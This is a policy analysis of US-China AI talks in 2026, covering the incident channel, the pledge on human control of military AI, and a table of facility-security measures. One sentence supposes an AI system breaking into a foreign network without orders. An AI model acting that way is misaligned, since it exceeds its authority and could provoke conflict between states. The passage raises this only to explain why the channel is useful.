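The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but so far they have agreed on little that would let either check the other's work. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says the leaders' meeting at the White House on 24 September launched a dialogue on AI but left the two countries' technological competition unresolved. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications.

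The American and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) say nearly the same thing, except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese one still calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

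The commentary account 玉渊谭天 wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that Chinese participants next hoped to agree on definitions of a major risk and of a serious loss of control, and on what each side must report and how quickly. They also wanted more countries to have a say. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods is a modest form of selective disclosure, since each country reveals how it looks for danger but not what it found.

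Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first applied this to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations, in remarks quoted by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

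It isn't clear whether the AI dialogue held its own session in November as planned. Writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next session as due that month and argued that the two countries should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

If an AI system broke into a foreign network without orders, its owner could use the incident channel to say so before the victim treated the intrusion as an attack. The pledge on military decisions is less relevant to preventive attacks, because human leaders would almost certainly order those themselves. Nothing announced so far limits computing power, opens a data centre to inspectors or rules out sabotage. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent called a continued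 American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Likely effects of each measure

In the table, E marks entries based on evidence from an actual case, which is named beside the entry, and R marks entries based on reasoning. Most of the cases are nuclear, so even the E entries are only analogies for AI.

| Measure | Theft | Visibility to rivals | Success of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
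| Isolated networks, tight control of weights | Less likely (R) | Lower (R) | Cyber-sabotage harder but still possible (E: Stuxnet); missiles unaffected (R) |
| Dividing knowledge among staff | Insights harder to steal (R) | Lower (R) | Little effect (R) |
| Burying facilities | Little effect (R) | Construction visible, contents hidden (E: Pickaxe Mountain) | Lower (E: Fordow) |
| Dispersing sites across distant regions | More places to guard (R) | Harder to count (R) | Lower (E: Amazon customers moved to other regions) |
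| Concealing sites | Little effect (R) | Much lower (E: Syria's reactor) | Lower until a rival finds them (E: Syria's reactor) |
| Publishing capacity and safety results | Little effect (R) | Higher, if rivals believe it (R) | Little effect (R) |
| Inspections and monitoring devices | Some added risk, mostly to insights (R) | Higher (E: Iran's uranium stockpile before June 2025) | Higher if building layouts leak (R) |
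| Siting away from cities and bases | Little effect (R) | Purpose clearer if the armed forces stay out (R) | Higher if air defences are further away (R) |
| Sharing the weights of older models | Less reason to steal, but more copies to guard (R) | Little effect (R) | Little effect, though the rival has less to gain by attacking (R) |
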